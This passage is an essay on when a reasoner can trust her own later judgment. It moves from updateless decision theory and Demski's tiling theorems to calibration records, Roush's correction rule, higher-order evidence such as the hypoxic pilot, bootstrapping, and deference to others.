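In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, you get $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying costs you $10 and gains you nothing, so under most decision theories you should refuse. Before the toss, you would therefore want to stop your later self from refusing, even though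 it will have made no mistake about the coin.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. It pays the $10, so it has no reason to interfere with itself here.

#### Three theorems

Demski and colleagues begin with an agent that chooses at the start how it will respond to everything it might observe. If its reward depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its actions has no later decisions to trust. They want the agent to trust later decisions that it can't predict in detail, as people have to.

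Their second theorem is about an agent that chooses each response separately, and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, forgets which, learns that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds confident that its other choice is red, it will press red, although green both times would be better. The theorem assumes that such traps never arise. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since the agent in effect trusts its decisions because it has assumed that they are good.

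In the third theorem, the agent doesn't know what it will do later. It knows only that it will follow the same decision rule, and it works out from this that it has no reason to modify itself. This is much closer to what people mean by trusting their own judgment, but it has demanding assumptions:

- Each possible modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.
- Learning how it will act in one situation doesn't change which act is best in another, in a sense that rules out coordination traps.
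- The agent must value its later choice at least as highly as the best option it could name now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.
- The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule.

The last assumption means the theorem doesn't cover a modest reasoner. Like Good, Demski and colleagues prove that an agent has no reason to protect itself from its later self if it is already certain that its later self will work properly.

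*Tiling Without Omniscience* starts to relax these assumptions. The paper reports that if an agent undervalues its later choice by some amount, the error carries through the proof without growing. An agent that might undervalue its later choice by up to 2 units could therefore prefer a modification by at most 2 units. For full trust, it would have to learn to reduce that error to zero for every modification it could make.

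Another paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, drops the idea that modifications are a special class of acts that always work. His *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) explains that the agent now treats every act as having some chance of disrupting its own computation. This makes the agent more like someone who worries that reading a book or joining a group will damage her judgment, though Demski calls the change an incremental improvement.

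#### Whether to trust earlier or later beliefs

Demski and colleagues would like to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction, so that an agent could trust itself without unlimited computing power. But an updateless agent judges its acts by the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little reasoning yet. An agent that acted on those beliefs would ignore whatever it had since learned by reasoning.

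The proposed answer is that the agent should act on what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. Suppose the coin in the mugging has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor asks only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and plan to pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses and pay, just as you would with a fair coin.

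This rule is sensible for coins, where it is clear what counts as an observation, but that is less clear when a reasoner changes its mind by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the reasoner's whole state of belief as the observation. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that this will lead to a better theorem under some further conditions. Demski is also working on when one logical inductor should trust another. MATS's page *Abram Demski* describes a version of this problem in which one inductor represents human science and philosophy and the other represents the progress of AI.

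## Earning trust from a record of successes and errors

The theorems about self-trust assume that the later self will work properly. Someone who isn't sure of this can check how often her reasoning has been right so far.

### Keeping the record

To make a usable record, she writes down each prediction before she knows the answer. She adds her credence in it, what would count as its coming true, and when she will check. Later she groups the predictions by credence and works out what share of each group came true. She is calibrated if the shares match the credences, so that, for example, 70 percent of the claims she was 70 percent sure of turn out to be true. Suppose that after a year her record looks like this:

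| Credence she wrote down | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

She is overconfident at 70 percent and badly overconfident at 90 percent. Since both groups of predictions came true equally often, her extra confidence in the 90 percent group was no sign that those predictions were more reliable. It could also lead her to accept losing bets.

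A short record is weak evidence. If she had made only five predictions at 90 percent and three had come true, she might just have been unlucky, because a calibrated person gets three or fewer right about 8 percent of the time. With 50 predictions, a calibrated person would get 30 or fewer right less than one time in a million. She also has to count every prediction, because leaving out the ones she would rather forget would make her look more accurate than she is.

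A forecaster can be calibrated without being well informed. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. A better forecaster might say 90 percent on a quarter of days and 10 percent on the rest, and also be calibrated. The average squared error is 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so both calibration and accuracy are worth tracking.

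Ann can start with questions that will be answered within days and on which mistakes do little harm, then add slower and harder ones as her results hold up. She should keep a separate record for each subject, because someone can deserve trust on one and not on another. She can also use her results to decide when to relax a limit on her actions. In her second problem, she should look at the coin if her chance of overreacting is below 1/7. If she has kept notes on 100 similar coins and overreacted to 5 of them, she can estimate that chance at about 5% instead of guessing.

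### Roush's rule for correcting a credence

Self-doubt is surprisingly hard to describe without contradiction. Suppose you are more than 99 percent confident of a claim, and know it. You can't consistently also believe there is a 5 percent chance that your high confidence is in something false, because that would mean a 5 percent chance that the claim is false. You seem to have to either revise your confidence without ever having doubted it or ignore the evidence that you are unreliable.

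Sherrilyn Roush, who discusses this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, solves it by separating a person's credence from the objective probability that she is right. Her calibration curve links the two:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

P is her credence and PR is an objective probability. The formula means that when she has a credence of x in q, the objective probability of q is y. In the table, y is 0.6 when x is 0.9. Roush's rule, Cal, tells her what to do with this information:

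P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

The argument for the rule runs as follows:

1. My credence in q is x.
2. When my credence in q is x, the objective probability of q is y.
3. So the objective probability of q is y.
4. My credence should match what I take the objective probability to be. Philosophers call this the Principal Principle.
5. So my credence in q should be y.

If she then updates by conditionalization, her credence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Roush calls this version of the rule Re-Cal. If she is unsure of her curve, she can average over the possible curves, weighting each by her confidence in it. Suppose she is 70 percent confident that her 90 percent claims come true 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent confident that they come true 90 percent of the time. Her new credence should be about 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69.

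Her evidence about q still matters under the rule, because it determines which point on the curve applies. The rule can also raise her credence. If 85 percent of the claims she is 70 percent sure of come true, she should become more confident.

#### Objections to the rule

It can be hard to choose which past predictions to count. Suppose half of her 50 predictions at 90 percent were about her work and half were about politics, and that 21 of the work predictions came true but only 9 of the political ones. Correcting to 60 percent would make her too cautious about work, where the right figure is 84 percent, and far too confident about politics, where it is 36 percent. Narrower groups fit each new case better but contain fewer predictions. Roush's curve is specific to one person and one claim, and Roush accepts that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of it.

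Step 3 can also fail when a person knows something that the curve leaves out. If she was 90 percent sure of rain and can now see it falling, she shouldn't lower her confidence to 60 percent. This exception is easy to abuse, since she may feel that today's argument is unusually clear and so unlike her past mistakes. But she may have felt the same way about many of those mistakes. To find out whether the feeling predicts accuracy, she would have to note each time she has it and score those predictions separately.

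She should use her old curve to correct a credence only once. Suppose she lowers a credence from 70 to 60 percent, and her 60 percent claims come true only 55 percent of the time. She shouldn't lower it again to 55, because that figure describes opinions she reached directly. Her corrected credences need their own tally. She also has to keep forming her first opinions as she did before. If she starts exaggerating them because she expects to mark them down, her old curve no longer applies.

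Correcting claims one at a time can also make her credences inconsistent. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that one candidate will win and gives the other two 5 percent each. If her 90 percent claims come true 60 percent of the time and her 5 percent claims come true 10 percent of the time, her corrected credences add up to only 80 percent. She would have to adjust all three together. Despite these objections, she can still use the rule to correct for a known error rate, but not to find out what that rate is.

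### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

A record is one kind of higher-order evidence. The most discussed example is about a pilot, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* calls Aisha. She reads her instruments and correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

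Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts this kind of evidence with an ordinary weather forecast. A new forecast may show that you should change your credence in sunshine, but it doesn't suggest that your earlier credence was less than perfectly rational. Aisha's altitude suggests that she may have reasoned badly from the evidence she already had. It gives only her a reason to doubt the calculation, even if someone on the ground made the same one from the same readings. If fuel were leaking from the tank, both of them would have to reconsider.

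Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* pairs the pilot example with one from Christensen. You solve a logic puzzle, and then a classmate tells you that someone has drugged your coffee. People who take the drug notice nothing, but they solve such puzzles only half the time.

#### Why she should lower her confidence

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) thinks it is common sense that the pilot should become much less confident, even if she has been lucky and her calculation is flawless. Pilots have crashed because hypoxia made them confident of terrible decisions, and flying magazines warn that the condition is hard to notice in oneself.

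If 100 pilots at this altitude all conclude that they have enough fuel, half of them are wrong, and they all fly on, about 50 will come down in the sea. Before the crashes, every pilot could say that her calculation was correct, and none could tell from how it felt whether she was right.

#### Why some philosophers disagree

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that lowering confidence in a sound conclusion breaks a rule of rationality. The argument is clearest if Aisha's readings guarantee that she has enough fuel:

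1. Learning her altitude takes none of those readings away, so her total evidence still guarantees that she has enough fuel.
2. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees.
3. So if she must also suspend judgment, rationality requires her to break one of its own requirements.

If the rule has an exception for people who may be reasoning badly, that exception needs its own exception, because a person can also get evidence that she has misapplied it, and so on. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if some final rule is immune to doubt, we shouldn't say the same of the original rule.

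Philosophers who accept this argument take one of two positions. "Steadfasters" think Aisha should dismiss the warning and remain confident in both her conclusion and her reasoning. "Level-splitters" think she should remain confident that she has enough fuel but doubt that her evidence supports this. Sophie Horowitz objects that a level-splitting pilot has to explain how she reached a belief she thinks is true but poorly supported, and can only say that she got lucky. She might even have to be grateful for the hypoxia, if it made her misread her evidence and so arrive at the truth.

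The view that higher-order evidence should lower confidence can undermine itself, because people can have higher-order evidence against it. If an equally able philosopher rejects the view, then someone who follows it should doubt it, and perhaps stop following it. Elga responds by exempting the view from doubt. Christensen thinks a person should keep following it even while doubting it, which means accepting a small amount of level-splitting.

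Philosophers also disagree about how much to lower confidence. Suppose Anton and Ana study the same evidence, and Anton correctly concludes q while Ana mistakenly concludes not-q. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 percent of the time. If each should match this figure, Anton should be 60 percent confident of q and Ana 60 percent confident of not-q, so Anton should be no more confident in his conclusion than Ana is in hers, even though he reasoned well. Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa propose instead that both should be 60 percent confident of q, because the evidence favours q. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ana can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know which conclusion the evidence favours. She can follow Roush's rule, but it leaves her 60 percent confident of the wrong answer.

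For a person deciding what to do, Elga has the better case. Lasonen-Aarnio may be right about what the instrument readings support, but Aisha has to act on her own interpretation of them, and she knows how often pilots in her position get it wrong. Even if her calculation was sound and deserved belief, she can't use that fact until she knows it was sound.

#### Beliefs that come from an accident of upbringing

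Elga thinks that some unsettling discoveries about a belief need not lower confidence in it. He imagines a scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard, went to Oxford, and now accepts a philosophical distinction he would have rejected if he had gone to Harvard.

Suppose both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students trust local experts more than those standards allow. Then the scholar, like the pilot, has evidence that he has reasoned in a way he himself thinks is bad, and he should become less confident. Now suppose the universities teach different standards and students apply them perfectly. Elga argues that the coin toss then gives the scholar no special reason for doubt. He may still worry that his standards are wrong, but that worry applies to everyone's standards, whether or not a coin chose them.

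Salamon's believer could be in either position. If he learns that his community accepts weak arguments for its faith that it would reject on any other subject, he has the pilot's kind of reason for doubt. On Elga's view, the case is different if he learns only that he would have believed something else had he grown up elsewhere. A record of predictions can reveal the first kind of fault, but two sets of standards may support all the same checkable predictions and still lead to different conclusions about God.

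### Checking a gauge against itself

Jonathan Vogel described a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and since the reading matches her belief, she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she has a perfect record and decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen raised a similar problem about the senses. Looking at things and noting that they are the colours they appear to be seems too easy a way to establish that your colour vision works.

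The driver's record is worthless because her check is certain to show that the gauge agrees with itself, whether it works or is stuck at "full". A result that is equally likely either way should not change her confidence in the gauge.

People can do the same with their own reasoning. A level-splitting pilot could fly at high altitude 50 times, mark each calculation as correct because she is confident of the answer, and conclude from her perfect score that hypoxia doesn't affect her. Rules that make her allow for her known error rate each time prevent this, because she never becomes confident enough to mark her answers correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is less clear whether these rules prevent the same mistake in someone who starts with no evidence about her reliability.

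A useful record therefore needs something other than the reasoner's opinion to score it. Even then, she has to use her eyes to read the result, remember what she predicted and reason about how the two compare. William Alston argued that this circularity is unavoidable for our basic sources of belief. Any argument that the senses have been reliable uses the senses to establish what happened, and any defence of reasoning uses reasoning.

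#### Trusting yourself without a guarantee

Richard Foley responds that people can reasonably trust their own faculties without a guarantee that those faculties are reliable. No inquiry could provide such a guarantee, because every inquiry depends on those same faculties. Foley adds that if I trust my own opinions without proof, I should give some initial trust to other people's, because their faculties and upbringings are broadly similar to mine.

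Elga's discussion of the scholar supports part of this view. The scholar may think he has no *independent* reason to believe his standards are right, and conclude that it is unreasonable to be confident in them. If this inference were valid, nobody could be confident of anything, since some mistaken sets of beliefs are consistent and seem right to the people who hold them. Anyone who rejects total scepticism therefore has to reject the inference, though Elga doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

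In his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky accepts that we can only examine our minds with our minds, but thinks we should do so using everything we know, including how brains go wrong. He distinguishes this from quoting a holy book to prove that the book is true, because someone who does that treats the book as beyond question, whereas a mind that examines itself may find and correct its faults.

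This difference is real, but it doesn't guarantee success. Yudkowsky imagines minds that expect things that often happened in the past to stop happening. If you tell them this rule has always failed, they take that as a reason to expect it to work next time. Their rule passes their own test, and no argument they would accept could change their minds.

In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield (2023) approaches the problem from the position of someone already in doubt. Doubting a belief means considering it without relying on it, but you must still rely on something else. For example, someone who doubts that her grandmother grew up in Massachusetts may not remember who told her, but she can still reason that a relative probably did, and that the relative was probably right.

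Sometimes this recovery fails. In another of Schoenfield's examples, a teacher comes home drunk and writes an answer key for a logic class. Last time she did this, only half of her answers were correct, although she had checked them repeatedly. Once she stops relying on the proof she wrote tonight, she has nothing to restore her confidence in it, so she leaves the work until morning. But Schoenfield thinks that if she had never started to doubt the proof, no appeal to accuracy could have made her doubt it, because giving up a belief you take to be true seems to make you less accurate.

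#### Independent checks

A driver can check a fuel gauge better with a dipstick than with the gauge's own readings. Suppose each method is wrong 10 percent of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the tank is equally likely to be full or not. When the two methods agree on whether it is full, they are right about 99 percent of the time. If both relied on the same faulty sensor, their agreement would add no evidence.

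Aisha can likewise measure her blood oxygen with a device that clips to her finger, or radio someone on the ground to redo the calculation. Redoing it herself is a much poorer check, since hypoxia could affect her both times. None of these checks would satisfy someone who demands a defence of reasoning that uses no reasoning. But they can reveal that she is impaired or mistaken, whereas the driver could never find a fault by checking the gauge against itself. Keeping a record requires only checks that can reveal errors, and such checks are enough to catch many ordinary faults.

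#### Valuing self-trust for its own sake

The philosopher Robert Pasnau suggests that part of the dispute about self-doubt is about the value of trusting yourself rather than about evidence. He is willing to grant that when you disagree with someone who you think is as likely as you are to be right, you should, from a purely rational standpoint, suspend judgment. But he thinks people also value trusting themselves, as they value trusting their friends, and that this can make it right, all things considered, to keep your belief. He also suggests that a person who does this may sometimes still have knowledge.

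This explains why it seems spineless to abandon every conviction that an able person rejects. However, valuing self-trust doesn't make a belief more likely to be true. Aisha may admire pilots who back their own judgment, but her admiration doesn't change how much fuel she has. Pasnau's point applies best to beliefs that a person doesn't have to stake much on.

### Salamon's five skills as practice

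*Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* describes five skills meant to make reasoning safer. Most of them are easier to practise with a record of successes and errors.

Implicit knowledge, such as habits, customs and gut expectations, may work better than a theory you have just made up, even when people defend it with bad reasons, but it may also work worse. Salamon advises checking what results different groups get and which prediction methods have succeeded where. You could write down both what your theory predicts and what you actually expect, then score them separately.

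People overestimate how likely long chains of reasoning are to be correct. If an argument has six steps, and each has a 92 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 61 percent chance of holding. Salamon recommends using several theories, datasets and experts, and searching for mistakes as hard as you would if your life depended on somebody else's theory. When the results conflict, she advises noticing that you are confused and looking for more information instead of taking a vote. She also recommends building safeguards and alternatives into your plans in case your best guess is wrong.

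**Rapid changes of belief are a warning sign.** Someone whose views swing with whatever she read last is giving too much weight to the arguments in front of her. Salamon adds that if you can predict what you will believe in a few years, you should consider believing it now. This advice is close to Reflection and fails in the same cases, such as when you expect a cult's books to persuade you whether or not they are true. Salamon also suggests asking whether discomfort with disagreement or with not knowing is causing the swings.

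**Expectations need updating as well as stated beliefs.** A person may be sure that there are no ghosts and still fear them, in which case her stated belief is the better guide. Or she may advocate communism but feel her stomach sink on a tour of Stalin's Russia, in which case she should trust the feeling. Salamon advises keeping both the belief and the feeling in mind, whichever you act on, and working out what each leads you to expect and why.

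**Ordinary motives can help set priorities.** Some people adopt a grand goal they don't really want, such as maximizing average happiness. They then lack the motivation to pursue it, or get drawn into actions they dread. Salamon treats concrete wishes as an anchor. Someone confused about the foundations of ethics still wants to pull a baby off the train tracks. A record of predictions is little help with this skill, because wishes can't be scored as right or wrong the way forecasts can.

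#### Does practice work?

There is good evidence that people can learn to state better probabilities. In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported an experiment in which people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. In a large forecasting tournament led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, volunteers who received less than an hour of training forecast world events 6 to 11 percent more accurately than untrained volunteers did.

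The evidence that training transfers to other tasks is weaker. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvements on several related tasks and none on two others. The tournament showed that training helps with questions about world events that have clear answers within months, but this doesn't establish that it would help with more abstract questions. Nobody has tested whether Salamon's five skills as a set make people reason better, so the case for them rests on their plausibility and on evidence about one part of them.

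### When to defer to other people

A person with a poor record, or none, might adopt the opinion of the experts or of the majority. This is a form of modest epistemology, which Yudkowsky rejects. On this view, she should ignore what she knows about her own reasoning and expect to be only as accurate as the average person who thinks they reason well.

He argues that this rule has absurd results. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake. If about a third of those who believe this at any time are asleep, the rule implies you should now be about 33 percent confident that you are dreaming. But waking experience gives you evidence that you are awake, and it doesn't matter that a dreamer would misuse the same reasoning. He also asks why modest people who don't believe in God are free to disagree with most of the world about that. If they may make an exception there, they are relying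 on their own judgment about when to defer.

Yudkowsky does defer when his past errors give him reason to. He and Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they can't recover. Salamon wanted to find volunteers and improvise a class. Yudkowsky insisted on writing a careful lesson first, which took two months and failed when someone tried it. He had heard her reasons but still misjudged who was more likely to be right. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

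Defenders of modesty reply with an argument from symmetry. Suppose Adam is 80 percent confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent confident. They have shared all their evidence and are equally good at identifying trees. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60 percent, and over thousands of trees his estimates would be more accurate than if he always sided with Adam. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favour Adam's estimate. The argument is stronger where experts are available, since they usually know the objection that an amateur thinks is decisive.

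Modest people can still think for themselves. They can report the credence their own reasoning supports, which gives others new information, and act on a different credence that takes everyone else's opinion into account. Averaging people's credences isn't always right. If two people start at 50 percent and each reach 70 percent from independent evidence, they should be about 84 percent confident after combining that evidence. And if a crowd copied its opinion from one person, the crowd's opinion should count for little more than that person's alone.

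The symmetry argument is persuasive when people have no evidence about who is more reliable, but Yudkowsky is right that they often have some. A record of who was right can settle many disagreements. If Adam has been right in 70 of his last 100 disagreements with Beatrice about trees, he should give his own view more weight. If neither has kept score, his feeling that he is the better judge is weak evidence, because Beatrice may feel the same about herself.

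### Questions that never settle

The four topics Salamon hesitated over were Pascal's wager, infinite ethics, the simulation argument and Boltzmann brains. None of these is likely to produce a result she could record. Even perfect calibration about elections and deadlines would not show that she reasons well about infinity, where her calibration might be very different without her ever finding out.

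Suppose that her 90 percent claims on ordinary subjects now come true 90 percent of the time. She began with a credence of 10 percent in the simulation argument's conclusion, and after a month's thought she feels 90 percent sure of it. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her good record carries over to this subject, and that otherwise her change of mind tells her nothing. If becoming convinced isn't itself evidence about which of these is true, her credence should be

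0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

If she instead thought there was an 80 percent chance that her record carried over, the result would be 0.74. So her answer depends heavily on that probability, which she can't get from the record.

She can get some indirect evidence about it. Many arguments on these subjects contain steps that she can check, such as a calculation or a claim about physics. She can ask a friend to plant errors in some unfamiliar arguments and see how many she finds. If she misses 12 out of 20, her failure to find a flaw in the simulation argument is only weak evidence that it has none. She can also record how often she reverses her opinion on such subjects. Frequent reversals show that at least some of her opinions were wrong, although a stable opinion could be wrong too. And she can test herself on old disputes once thought impossible to settle, if she doesn't already know how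 they ended.

These tests are better at revealing weakness than at establishing strength. Someone who fails to find the errors a friend planted in arguments about infinity has good reason not to trust her own conclusions about it. Finding them all shows that she can detect the kinds of mistake her friend knows how to make, but she could still miss one that everyone, including her friend, is making.

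Schoenfield offers a different way to keep a belief that no record supports. She considers her belief that people aren't reincarnated, which she thinks she holds because of where she grew up. When she sets aside everything else she believes for the same reason, she can no longer make a case for it. She is left with no definite opinion, only a wide range of credences that all seem open to her, whereas the drunk teacher ends up at 50 percent. Schoenfield argues that nothing in this state shows that having no opinion would be more accurate than a belief within the range, so she sees no reason to give hers up.

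She points out that the same reasoning would permit her to believe in reincarnation. The reasoning also implies that if she is sure, while in doubt, that the credence should be below 99 percent, she shouldn't return to being more than 99 percent confident. That may matter a great deal for Pascal's wager, where even a small remaining credence can determine what one should do.
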